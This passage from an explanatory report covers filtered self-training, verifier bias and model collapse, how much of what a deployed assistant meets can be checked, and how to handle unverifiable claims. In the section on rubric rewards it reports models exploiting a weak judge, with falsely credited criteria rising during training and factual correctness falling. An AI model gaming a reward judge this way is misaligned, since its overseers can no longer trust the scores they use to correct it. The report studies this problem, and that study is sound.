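Yi and colleagues prove the same for any number of coefficients. After *k* rounds, the learner's expected squared distance from the checker's centre is at most *ρ*²ᵏ times its starting value, plus sampling error. The factor *ρ* is below 1 and depends on the checker's strictness (0.29 for the strict checker here and 0.77 for the lenient one), so the influence of the real data fades at a steady rate. The sampling error vanishes only if the number of accepted points keeps growing each round. With 100 accepted readings in every round, the estimate in the example would keep fluctuating around 0.9, typically about 0.01 away. Without a checker, the estimate would drift at random, and with 100 readings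 a round it would typically be 0.2 from its starting point after 100 rounds.

A learner can also pass the true value on its way to the checker's centre. Starting from 1.2, the lenient checker takes it to 1.098, 1.042 and 1.006 in the first three rounds, which looks like a near-perfect result. The fourth round takes it to 0.980, and later rounds take it down to 0.9. Yi and colleagues expect any mildly biased checker to produce early gains that level off or reverse, and they consider mild bias the most realistic case.

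The pass rate rises as the learner moves away from the truth, so an operator who watched only this number would think the learner was improving. The strict checker accepts 62% of the readings from a learner that has the true value, 64% from one at 0.98 and 68% from one at 0.9. A checker that rules out errors in only one direction is worse, because the estimate never settles. Yi and colleagues show that if the checker rejects only readings that are too high, the estimate falls without limit.

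### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 of them, then put it through 40 rounds of generating, checking and retraining. The checker was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and it kept the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. They measured quality with FID, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike.

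With a checker trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator's best FID was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on the full collection. Without a checker, the images degraded badly. Checkers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. The generator improved because the checker had learned from real images that the generator never saw. When the generator began with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented collapse.

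A second measure, how well the generator accounts for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on the full collection (lower is better). Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed the speed but barely changed the final value. The images kept looking sharper as this measure worsened, because the checker tested only for realism.

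For the language experiment, Yi and colleagues first trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles, and they kept for retraining the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, its score stayed around the starting point, so retraining on unfiltered output did no clear harm here either. But the checker compared the model's summaries with human-written ones, which makes it close to an answer key. The experiment supports the short-term gain and the plateau, but it did not test how a biased checker affects a language model.

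### When an imperfect checker is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reached a more hopeful result for questions with two possible answers. A model labels the questions and gets a share *p* of them wrong. The checker keeps some of the right labels and some of the wrong ones, at rates that match coverage *c* and the false-accept rate *a*. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels becomes perfectly accurate if

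*p* < 1/(1 + *a*/*c*),

and perfectly wrong if *p* is above that threshold. The condition is the same as requiring contamination below one half. A checker with coverage of 0.5 and a false-accept rate of 6% would meet it even if 89% of the incoming labels were wrong.

This is much more forgiving than the example above because a yes-or-no question needs only a majority of correct answers, and more data averages out the errors. When the answer is a number, accepted values that err mostly in one direction shift the average, even if each is nearly right. A majority doesn't help with separate facts, since a hundred true claims about other people don't correct a false one about Alice's birthplace. That is why Metales and Grabenheinrich's model learned nearly every lie that its simulated judge approved.

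The theorem covers a single round of training. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that a weak checker gave its best results with about 10,000 accepted examples and worse results with more, as one would expect if the checker's errors become the main problem once sampling error is gone.

Feng and colleagues also trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. It got 20.2% of them right to within 1%. When it proposed 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. The researchers then trained new models on its answers, using checkers that kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones.

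- With no checking, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, gave a model worse than the one that had produced them.
- With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.
- The new model broke even at a threshold value of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that passes about 54% of wrong answers.

By a rough calculation, two thirds of the training answers at the break-even point were wrong by this strict standard. But these checkers made random errors, which do less harm than a recurring gap in a test suite.

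A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. In a summarisation experiment with Llama-2-7B, Feng and colleagues had a stronger model, Llama-3, select the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random selection, while training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model better than the original. This is consistent with the evidence against self-checking, because Llama-2 was choosing among summaries of different articles, many of them new to it, and could favour the ones that were easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue task, it had to choose among answers to the same question, and self-selection did not help.

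### Which material gets through

In Yi and colleagues' model, the learner gets the same number of accepted points for every kind of input, however many answers the checker rejects. A real gate would pass plenty of material on some subjects and hardly any on others. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) removes that simplification and uses a perfect checker that accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. Even then, stricter checking does not always help. If the learner's answers vary little compared with the size of its errors, the checker mostly passes answers to questions the learner already answers well, and its original errors remain.

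The one-dimensional example shows why. If the learner at 0.6 had readings that scattered by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the nearest value the strict checker accepts would be five standard deviations away, and almost nothing would pass. Some randomness gives the checker better answers to select, but too much adds noise. Sheen and Zhou also studied updating only some of the coefficients, much as a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. In some conditions, tightening the checker first lowered the error and then raised it, because errors in the frozen coefficients remained and fewer points passed. When all the coefficients were updated and the checker was strict enough relative to the learner's randomness, repeated rounds shrank the initial error at a steady rate.

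Training a model on its top-ranked outputs narrows what it produces, even when all the outputs are acceptable. On the image service Midjourney, users get four pictures per request and pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures they picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that retrains only on such choices. If people choose from many candidates, each round multiplies the share of an output *x* by e^*r*(*x*), where *r*(*x*) is its score, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The average score rises until only the highest-scoring outputs remain.

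Suppose a model writes proofs in two equally correct styles, each half the time, and a judge scores one style 0.1 higher. The favored style makes up 73% of the proofs after ten rounds and more than 99% after fifty. In the theory, a pass-or-fail check doesn't have this effect, because outputs that share the top score keep their original proportions. It can still remove a kind of output that it rejects more often than others. Yi and colleagues selected the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because the digits that are easiest to draw would otherwise have crowded out the rest.

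Ferbach and colleagues also found that mixing real data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the real distribution. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, found that alternating at random between two scoring rules can preserve some variety without real data. If each rule favors a different kind of output, the model keeps producing both kinds, roughly in proportion to how often each rule is used. This requires that the model produce both kinds at the start and that each rule give clearly lower scores to the kind the other favors. Outputs that neither rule favors still disappear. A gate with several checkers could preserve variety in this way, but variety doesn't protect against an error that all the checkers share.

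### From the theory to a deployed model

Large models would probably drift in the same direction, because the argument depends only on a model learning from what a checker accepts and on the checker's errors leaning one way. How fast and how far they would drift is unknown, since neither Yi and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained a large language model over many rounds with a biased checker. Yi and colleagues also note that language may have no single "true model" to measure the error against. If the result holds, a model rewarded for edits that programmers keep would move towards such code, including the kinds of faulty code they tend to overlook.

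*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that learn from verified outcomes, that the gate shifts collapse toward the checker's preferences without preventing it. The advantage, on this account, is that people can measure the checker's error on a separate set of difficult cases, though they would have to do so again as the model changes. Checkers with almost no bias should do best. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) counts training on Lean's verdicts among the clear successes of learning from generated data.

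A deployed model also learns from outside material, which these theories mostly leave out. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) considers a stream of real data mixed with the model's own output and filtered by an error-prone detector. The share of real data after filtering follows the contamination formula, with "machine-made" in place of "false". If half the stream is real and the detector passes 90% of real items and 20% of generated ones, 82% of what remains is real, though real text can also be false.

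How much outside material helps depends on whether it goes through the same checker. In the one-dimensional example, if half the candidates in each round are genuine new readings of the true value, the rest come from the learner, and all of them go through the strict checker, the learner settles at 0.916 instead of 0.900. Even if every candidate were genuine, it would settle at only 0.929, because the checker rejects 31% of genuine readings as too high and 7% as too low. If the genuine readings skipped the checker and made up half the training data, the learner would settle at about 0.96, but the operator would need some other reason to trust them.

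## How much of what a deployed model meets can be checked

A gated model can learn only from candidates that the checker can judge. Most experiments so far used candidates that came with a way to check them, such as programming exercises with tests or statements about invented people with source sentences. A deployed assistant receives whatever people type. The share of this that a checker could judge depends on how one defines "checkable" and on whether one measures requests, claims or tasks.

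### What makes something checkable

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks a neural network can learn to do well. In the passage, reproduced by Willison (2025), he says a system can practise a task if the environment is resettable, so that a new attempt can begin, efficient, so that the system can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt.

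A write gate needs less than Karpathy's conditions require. To store "the reading room closes at 20:00", a system only has to check that one candidate, which it can do against the library's page, even though there is nothing to practise. Likewise, the bank's database can confirm a refund. A person can also check candidates, though not millions of them. Karpathy's conditions therefore describe where a model can train itself to a high standard, but they leave out many candidates that a gate could still check.

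Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks how far a task's input settles what the right output is. The measure is a *reliability ceiling*,

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Majumdar proves that no model can exceed the ceiling, however large it is, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks.

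The gap below 1 has a resolvable part and a subjective part. Suppose a task has eight equally likely right answers, or three bits of uncertainty, and the request rules out four of them. That removes one bit, so the ceiling is one third. If a document would narrow the remaining four answers to one, the two missing bits are resolvable. If the document leaves two answers and the choice between them is a matter of taste, one of the missing bits is subjective, and retrieval cannot raise the ceiling above two thirds. Majumdar sorts tasks by these gaps.

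| Class | What is missing from the input | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Information that exists somewhere | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | Something subjective, with no fixed value | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

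As support, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models' scores have bunched together. The scores bunched near perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below perfect on most writing benchmarks. That fits the theory, although unreliable grading of stories could produce the same pattern.

Majumdar's scheme sorts tasks by whether a right answer exists, but a write gate needs evidence it can obtain. The claim about stuffed tigers in Japan before the Meiji era is either true or false, so the scheme would call it "ideally verifiable", yet the VeriScore researchers could not settle it. A true theorem that no available prover can prove would also count as ideally verifiable, but a gate could not confirm it.

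Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a check can rule out omissions only where a formal system can decide the property being checked. Substituting 3 into *x*² = 9 shows that 3 is a solution but does not reveal that −3 is missing from the answer. Algebra can decide whether the answer is complete. Fact-checking and diagnosis have no such system for the open world, so at best they confirm individual statements against independent evidence. The paper is a single-author conceptual preprint, and checking did not improve accuracy in two of its four case studies, but this argument does not depend on them.

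The limit affects some claims much more than others. One good source is enough to confirm that the main library is open on Sundays, but confirming that it is the *only* one open requires a complete list of libraries, and confirming that something never happened requires a complete record. A university can publish such a list for its own buildings, but few subjects have one, so a careful checker will often return no verdict on claims containing "only", "never" or "all".

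### Requests

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of what people ask for. The researchers took the opening messages in English from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Cleaning left 294,333 distinct prompts. Software grouped these by topic, and the researchers discarded the 142,702 that fitted no group. A language model judged that a web search could verify a response to 45.8% of the rest.

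That percentage leaves out nearly half of the prompts. The verifiable share of the whole collection would be 24% if a search could verify none of the discarded prompts, and 72% if it could verify all of them. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the discarded prompts as overly specific requests for niche needs. Those are presumably harder to check than average, which would put the true figure in the lower part of the range. But the criterion was web search, so the percentage doesn't account for tests or proofs that could check some requests for code or mathematics. The conversations also date from when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the strongest models.

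Many requests also mix material that a search can check with material that it can't. In the benchmark built from the checkable prompts, the most common topics were travel itineraries (8.9%), medical questions (6.5%) and recipes (4.9%). A source can confirm the opening hours and train times in an itinerary for Rome, but not the judgement that three days are enough.

### Claims

Counting claims avoids that problem. Song and colleagues, who built VeriScore, measured how many verifiable claims GPT-4 made per sentence in answers to different kinds of prompts.

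| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 |
| Conversations that users had shared online | 0.92 |
| Answers to short factual questions | 1.00 |
| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

These figures are ratios of verifiable claims to sentences. One sentence may contain three claims and the next none, so 0.92 does not mean that 92% of sentences contained a verifiable claim. The stories were about 34 sentences long, so an average story contained about one verifiable claim.

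A claim can be verifiable in form and still get no verdict. People labelled 320 claims for VeriScore and found 42% inconclusive. Some were too vague, such as a claim that an unnamed "systematic review" on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. For others, the search results left out part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. Among the claims that three people all judged, none was inconclusive because sources disagreed. The annotators saw only titles and excerpts, so opening the pages would probably have settled some of the inconclusive claims.

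The wording of a claim also affects whether it can be checked. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B made more claims that their checker could not decide than the 70B version did. They attribute this to the larger model's more frequent use of words such as "solid" and "well-known", which no search can confirm. A gate that removes such words before checking could make some of these claims checkable.

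How often a claim gets no verdict also depends on the checker. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 87,421 claims that fact-checking organisations had already rated. They used language models to filter these, keeping the 77% with enough information in their text to judge. They then removed 5,204 claims that relied on a picture or video, along with claims in rarely used languages, which left 61,514. Of five models, GPT-4o rated these claims most accurately (73%) but declined to classify 43% of them. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10% and was 63% accurate.

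Professional fact-checkers had reached a verdict on every one of those claims, so GPT-4o's refusals were due more to the model than to the claims. An operator could leave fewer candidates undecided by choosing a less cautious judge, but would probably write more false ones.

### Obscure subjects

All of these samples favour topics that many people write about. To reach less popular topics, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopaedia from memory. The model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote an article for each suitable link in it, and repeated this with the new articles until it had written about a million. A small judge model then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the companion paper that presents the website, breaks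 the results down by the number of links between a subject and the starting article.

| Subjects | With a Wikipedia article | Claims confirmed | Claims refuted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link away | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The share of claims confirmed falls by 38 percentage points between one link and six, while the share refuted never rises above 2%. Almost all of the drop is matched by a rise in claims without a verdict.

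The last three columns include only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, so they understate the problem. For subjects without one, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 websites that they had vetted. They found usable material for 71.8% of these subjects and could confirm 57.6% of the claims about them. Combining the two groups in the random sample gives

0.567 × 68.4% + 0.433 × 0.718 × 57.6% ≈ 57% confirmed,

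with about 1% refuted and 42% undecided.

The data cannot show whether the model asserts more falsehoods as subjects become more obscure, though Saeed and Razniewski write in the companion paper that it does not. A source refutes a claim only if it covers the same point, and sources cover few points about obscure subjects, so most false claims about those subjects will end up undecided. The model also probably makes more errors on them, since Davidson and colleagues found that a model needs a minimum amount of exposure to learn a fact. Elsewhere in the companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski say more cautiously that the undecided claims may be rare knowledge or plausible invention, and that the evidence does not settle which.

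Some of the undecided claims can be settled with a better search. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia confirmed four, and the vetted websites confirmed five of the six left undecided.

### Work and software

For an agent, what needs checking is a finished task. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by how easily a model could learn each through reinforcement learning. A language model first set aside the tasks that need a physical body, which were 43.9% of those it scored, and gave them zero. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight scales, including how well an automatic process can verify the result, how easily software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. The index converts the average rating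 to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100.

A task with an average rating of 5.5 therefore scores 50. Data entry keyers had the highest average of any occupation, at 76. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office support 53 and construction 8. Of the eight scales, the two lowest-scoring were verification and how much the task varies from one instance to the next. Concrete output and access through software tools scored highest. A model can often access a task and produce output that is hard to check.

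The index is not a percentage of tasks that can be checked. Physical work scores zero because it lacks a simulation, although the result is often easy to see, as with a sanded floor. The verification scale also gives credit for judge models and written grading rubrics, so it is looser than an external check. Three language models from different companies ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of 0.965 and above. Their agreement is some evidence that the ratings are right, but not proof, because models also share errors.

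Even software, which should be the easiest kind of work to check, can't be tested until someone installs the right version of every library the project depends on, and many projects document this badly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes an agent that does this setup automatically. It looks up earlier builds that worked and stops itself when it starts repeating steps. It succeeded 40% of the time, and StepFun, an AI company, ended up with 50,000 working environments from more than 15,000 GitHub repositories.

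The figure applies to an outsider trying to rebuild other people's projects. A programmer who uses an assistant at work usually has the project running already. In that case, how well the gate works depends on whether good tests cover the change. Many tests are poor, even in collections built for testing models, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

### A rough estimate

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the share of requests that a checker could decide. The estimate multiplies the share of each kind of request by the share of its content that a checker can decide, so an itinerary counts as half a request if a checker can decide half its claims.

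| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests outside code and mathematics that a web search could check | 24% | 46% | 72% |
| Claims in those requests on which a search gives a verdict | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| Code and mathematics requests with a verdict, general assistant | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Code requests with a verdict, coding tool | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The first row gives the FactBench share and its two extremes. In the second row, 58% matches both VeriScore's human labels and the combined LLMpedia sample, and 70% is the LLMpedia rate for subjects that have a Wikipedia article. The low value of 40% is a guess that allows for users' claims being more local and recent than those in either study.

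The last two rows rest on another guess: that between a quarter and three quarters of code changes come with usable tests. For a general assistant, the calculation multiplies this share by StepFun's 40% success rate. For a coding tool, it assumes that the project already runs. Mathematics is given the same rate as code. That may be a little low, since the best process for translating and proving competition problems succeeded about 36% of the time.

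The share of requests that involve code or mathematics depends on the product. Studies of conversations with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite, both found that use is concentrated in information work, a category much wider than code. If the share is 10% for a general assistant, the middle estimate is

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.46 × 0.58 ≈ 26%.

| Product | Low | Middle | High |
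|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, 10% code and mathematics | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| Coding tool, 90% code | 23% | 48% | 73% |

The result for the general assistant hardly depends on the 10% figure. Changing it to 5% leaves the middle estimate at 26%, and changing it to 30% gives 25%, because code without a working project is about as hard to check as an ordinary question. The largest source of uncertainty is the half of the FactBench prompts that nobody labelled. The true figure is probably nearer the middle of the range than either end, because it is unlikely that all the low values are right or that all the high values are.

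The estimate counts all verdicts, including incorrect ones. It leaves out checks by people, which would raise it. It also treats requests as candidates, but a user who asks for a poem may mention that the library has changed its hours, and that remark could be more useful for the model to learn than anything in the poem.

### Counting by value

Answers dense with facts dominate any count of verifiable claims. Suppose a model answers a request for a story and a request for a biography in 34 sentences each. At the densities Song and colleagues measured, the story would contain about one verifiable claim and the biography about 71. The biography answers only one of the two requests but supplies nearly all of the verifiable claims, so a model that learned only from verified claims would pick up biographical facts and almost nothing about writing stories.

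The share that can be checked falls again when claims are weighted by their value to the model, because a model gains most from learning what it doesn't already know. In LLMpedia, sources were enough to settle 96% of the claims about subjects one link from the start and 57% of those about subjects six links away. Suppose a deployed model meets 80 familiar claims and 20 obscure ones, and they can be checked at these same rates. A checker could then settle 88% of the claims. If each obscure claim is worth ten times as much to the model as a familiar one, the claims it could settle would carry only 68% of the total value. The gap would widen with claims that no website covers yet, such as a change that a department announced in a meeting this morning.

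Paid work shows a weaker version of this pattern. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index rises from 34 in the lowest-paid decile of positions to 43 in the eighth, then drops to 39 in the highest. By seniority, it peaks in the middle ranks and is lowest for executives, at 34. They told the rating models to consider the occupation, so drafting a letter scores differently for a legal secretary, who mostly follows templates, than for a chief executive, whose letter may convey a strategic decision. Software can check whether a letter follows a template, but it may take years to find out whether a strategic decision was right.

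### Which way it is moving

Companies are spending heavily to make more work checkable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list start-ups that build simulated offices with an email inbox, a chat program and a browser, where an agent can attempt the same task repeatedly. They also report that Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents. StepFun found that training a model to build software environments improved its coding, and vice versa, so its 40% figure may soon be out of date.

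According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in a 2026 talk that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which that happens.

Part of the growth comes from a broader use of the word "verifiable". StepFun counts science and mathematics answers as verifiable when a language model checks them, and reports that training worked better with this check than with a rule-based program. For open-ended requests, it trains on scores from another model that compares each response with a fixed reference. These methods extend training to new kinds of work but introduce the judge models' errors. So the share of work that companies can train on will probably grow faster than the share that an external check can confirm.

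Fact-checking may not follow the same trend. Better search will settle more of the claims that sources already cover, as in the example of the annual meeting. It will not help with claims that no source covers, and the growing number of machine-written pages makes it harder to find independent sources. The people who hold the information can do more about this than the developers of checkers. If a university publishes its own opening hours, regulations and staff list on dated pages and keeps them current, a checker can judge claims that it cannot judge now, including claims with "only" in them.

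## What to do with what cannot be checked

A nurse tells her hospital's assistant, "From Monday, two of us have to check every insulin dose." The system extracts a checkable claim and searches the hospital's intranet. The insulin page dates from the spring and doesn't cover how many nurses must check a dose, so the gate can neither confirm nor reject the claim. The nurse may be passing on a decision from this morning's ward meeting, or she may have misunderstood a trial on another ward. By the rough estimate above, a general assistant can neither confirm nor reject about three quarters of the claims it encounters, so it needs a rule for handling them.

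### Discarding it

The simplest rule is to discard every claim that the check cannot decide. This needs no extra software and lets in no unchecked falsehoods, but it loses every true claim that has no source yet, as the judge phi4 did in the experiment with invented people. If 30% of undecided claims are false, discarding 100 of them keeps out 30 false claims and loses 70 true ones. Under this rule, however many nurses correct the assistant, it will keep describing the old insulin procedure until somebody updates the page.

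Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that a claim is true, *b* the benefit of storing it if it is, and *h* the harm of storing it if it isn't. Storing is better on average when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*h*, which means

*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If harm and benefit are equal, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the harm is ten times the benefit, *q* has to exceed 91%. A false rule that two nurses must check each dose wastes a colleague's time, while a false rule that one nurse is enough could injure a patient. So an operator could reasonably store the two-nurse rule and refuse the one-nurse rule, even if the same person reported both.

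Discarding claims that cannot be checked also loses evidence. If ten nurses mention the new rule in a week, a system that keeps no record of unverified remarks treats each one as the first.

### Storing it with a mark that bars it from learning

The memory system in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* does not learn from task receipts that nobody can prove genuine, nor does it accept them as authority for an agent to run anything. The level of trust depends on whether somebody can verify the evidence, regardless of its content or its supplier's reputation.

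The same approach would work for the nurse's remark. The system would store it with her role, the date and the label "unconfirmed", and a later check could remove the label once the hospital publishes the rule. Storing the remark takes few resources and lets the system record how often the claim comes up.

There is hardly any evidence on how well this works. The developers report that the mark had operated only once, in a demonstration, and that they have not tested whether restricting learning this way makes an agent behave better. They also found that the learning parts of their system had not yet learned anything, so the mark had little to prevent.

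A mark also has to follow every copy of the claim. Suppose the assistant writes a weekly summary of its conversations that includes "insulin doses need two checks". If the summary has no mark, the remark enters the store unmarked, much as deleted lessons return when an agent summarises its old runs. A summary could inherit the mark of its least trusted source, but then a single unconfirmed remark would stop the model from learning from any of the summary.

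### Reading it at answer time, outside the weights

A marked note is still useful if the assistant can read it when somebody asks. The assistant could reply that the insulin page doesn't cover the question, that a nurse said on Tuesday that two people must now check each dose, and that the ward manager can confirm it. The note keeps the source and the doubt next to the claim, while a weight update has no separate place to store them.

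O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how well facts survive in the weights. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts, one of which was that Zorvathine, a made-up metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

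They then asked questions that were not in the training data, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only repeated the fact. The original model got 4% right. When the prompt included the fact, it got 91% right under lenient grading.

The table gives strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts after the model learned the twentieth. In distillation, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt teaches a copy without it.

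| How the model learned each fact | Questions on earlier facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the learner's own answers | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples of each fact | 46% |

Comparing the 91% with the 46% exaggerates the difference because the two scores come from different grading rules. A fairer comparison is between two strictly graded scores from the model that had learned from varied examples. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, it scored about 46% from its weights and 77% when the prompt included the fact again.

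Writing facts into the weights also damaged the model's other abilities. On 100 unrelated questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and following a format, its average fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the twenty writes. How well a fact survived depended mostly on how the model learned the facts after it. Strict accuracy on the earlier fact was 8% to 9% when ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. So if a hospital carelessly wrote unconfirmed remarks into the weights, the model could lose confirmed facts it had learned earlier.

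Forgetting doesn't reliably remove a false fact either. For facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use at all, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's probability remained. O'Neill and colleagues do not show that anyone could recover these facts, but the result is a reason not to rely on later updates to erase an earlier mistake.

The models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the invented facts contradicted what they had already learned, which makes learning harder. The prompt also contained only the fact in question. A hospital's store would hold thousands of notes, and the assistant would have to find the right one each time and use computing time to read it. A false note would still cause wrong answers, though a person could quickly delete it.

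### Applying a weaker check

For work that has no single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model applies one by one. Each criterion is either something to include or a mistake to avoid, and has a weight. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for advice to a patient on insulin gives 3 points for explaining the signs of low blood sugar, 2 for naming someone to call, and 2 for not suggesting a new dose. An answer that explains the signs, names no one to call and suggests no new dose scores (3 + 2)/7, or about 0.71. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check.

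Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often judges apply such criteria wrongly. They compared several judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
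|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These appear to be shares of all verdicts, since they and the judge's agreement rate add up to 100%. The false-accept rate is a share of only the criteria that an answer failed to meet, so it must be higher than the figures in the "wrongly credited" columns.

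Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these rewards, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. As in the training on decimal sums, a weak checker became less reliable as the model adapted to it.

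Training on medical prompts with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, left another problem. Panel judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% for being correct or avoiding something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence that the rubrics' weighting caused this is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

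Developers can test the rubric itself before using it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes rubrics for scoring rewritten search queries. A rubric enters training only if it ranks rewrites in the order experts prefer and its scores match human labels on held-out pairs. Similarly, a new software test must pass on correct code and fail on wrong code. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns open-ended material into multiple-choice questions that a program can grade exactly, although a person or model must first decide which option is right.

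None of this would help much with the nurse's remark. A rubric for new hospital rules might require the remark to name a procedure, a start date and the staff concerned. Her remark would meet all three criteria, but so would an invented rule. Rubrics are better suited to judging a discharge letter or an explanation, where more of what matters is in the text.

### Waiting for an outcome

Some undecided claims can be checked later. The system can turn the nurse's remark into a forecast, "by 1 November, the insulin page will require two checks", and look at the page on that date. It could also check whether the dosing records show two signatures from Monday on. The forecasting agent in Live-Evo similarly adjusted the weight of its lessons after learning who had won a match.

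Resolved forecasts could also train the weights, with the Brier score as the penalty. Suppose an event has a true chance *q* and the model states *p*. The expected penalty for a yes-or-no question is proportional to

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by stating its honest probability, and no judge is involved.

The main drawback is delay. The nurse's remark is most useful in the first days, before the page changes, when the system cannot yet check it. Lessons about how to do a job take even longer to check, because one result is weak evidence. If a lesson raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 360 tasks with the lesson and 360 without it. Waiting also favours claims that later produce evidence the system can check. If the hospital never writes the rule down, the forecast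 will fail even though the nurse was right.

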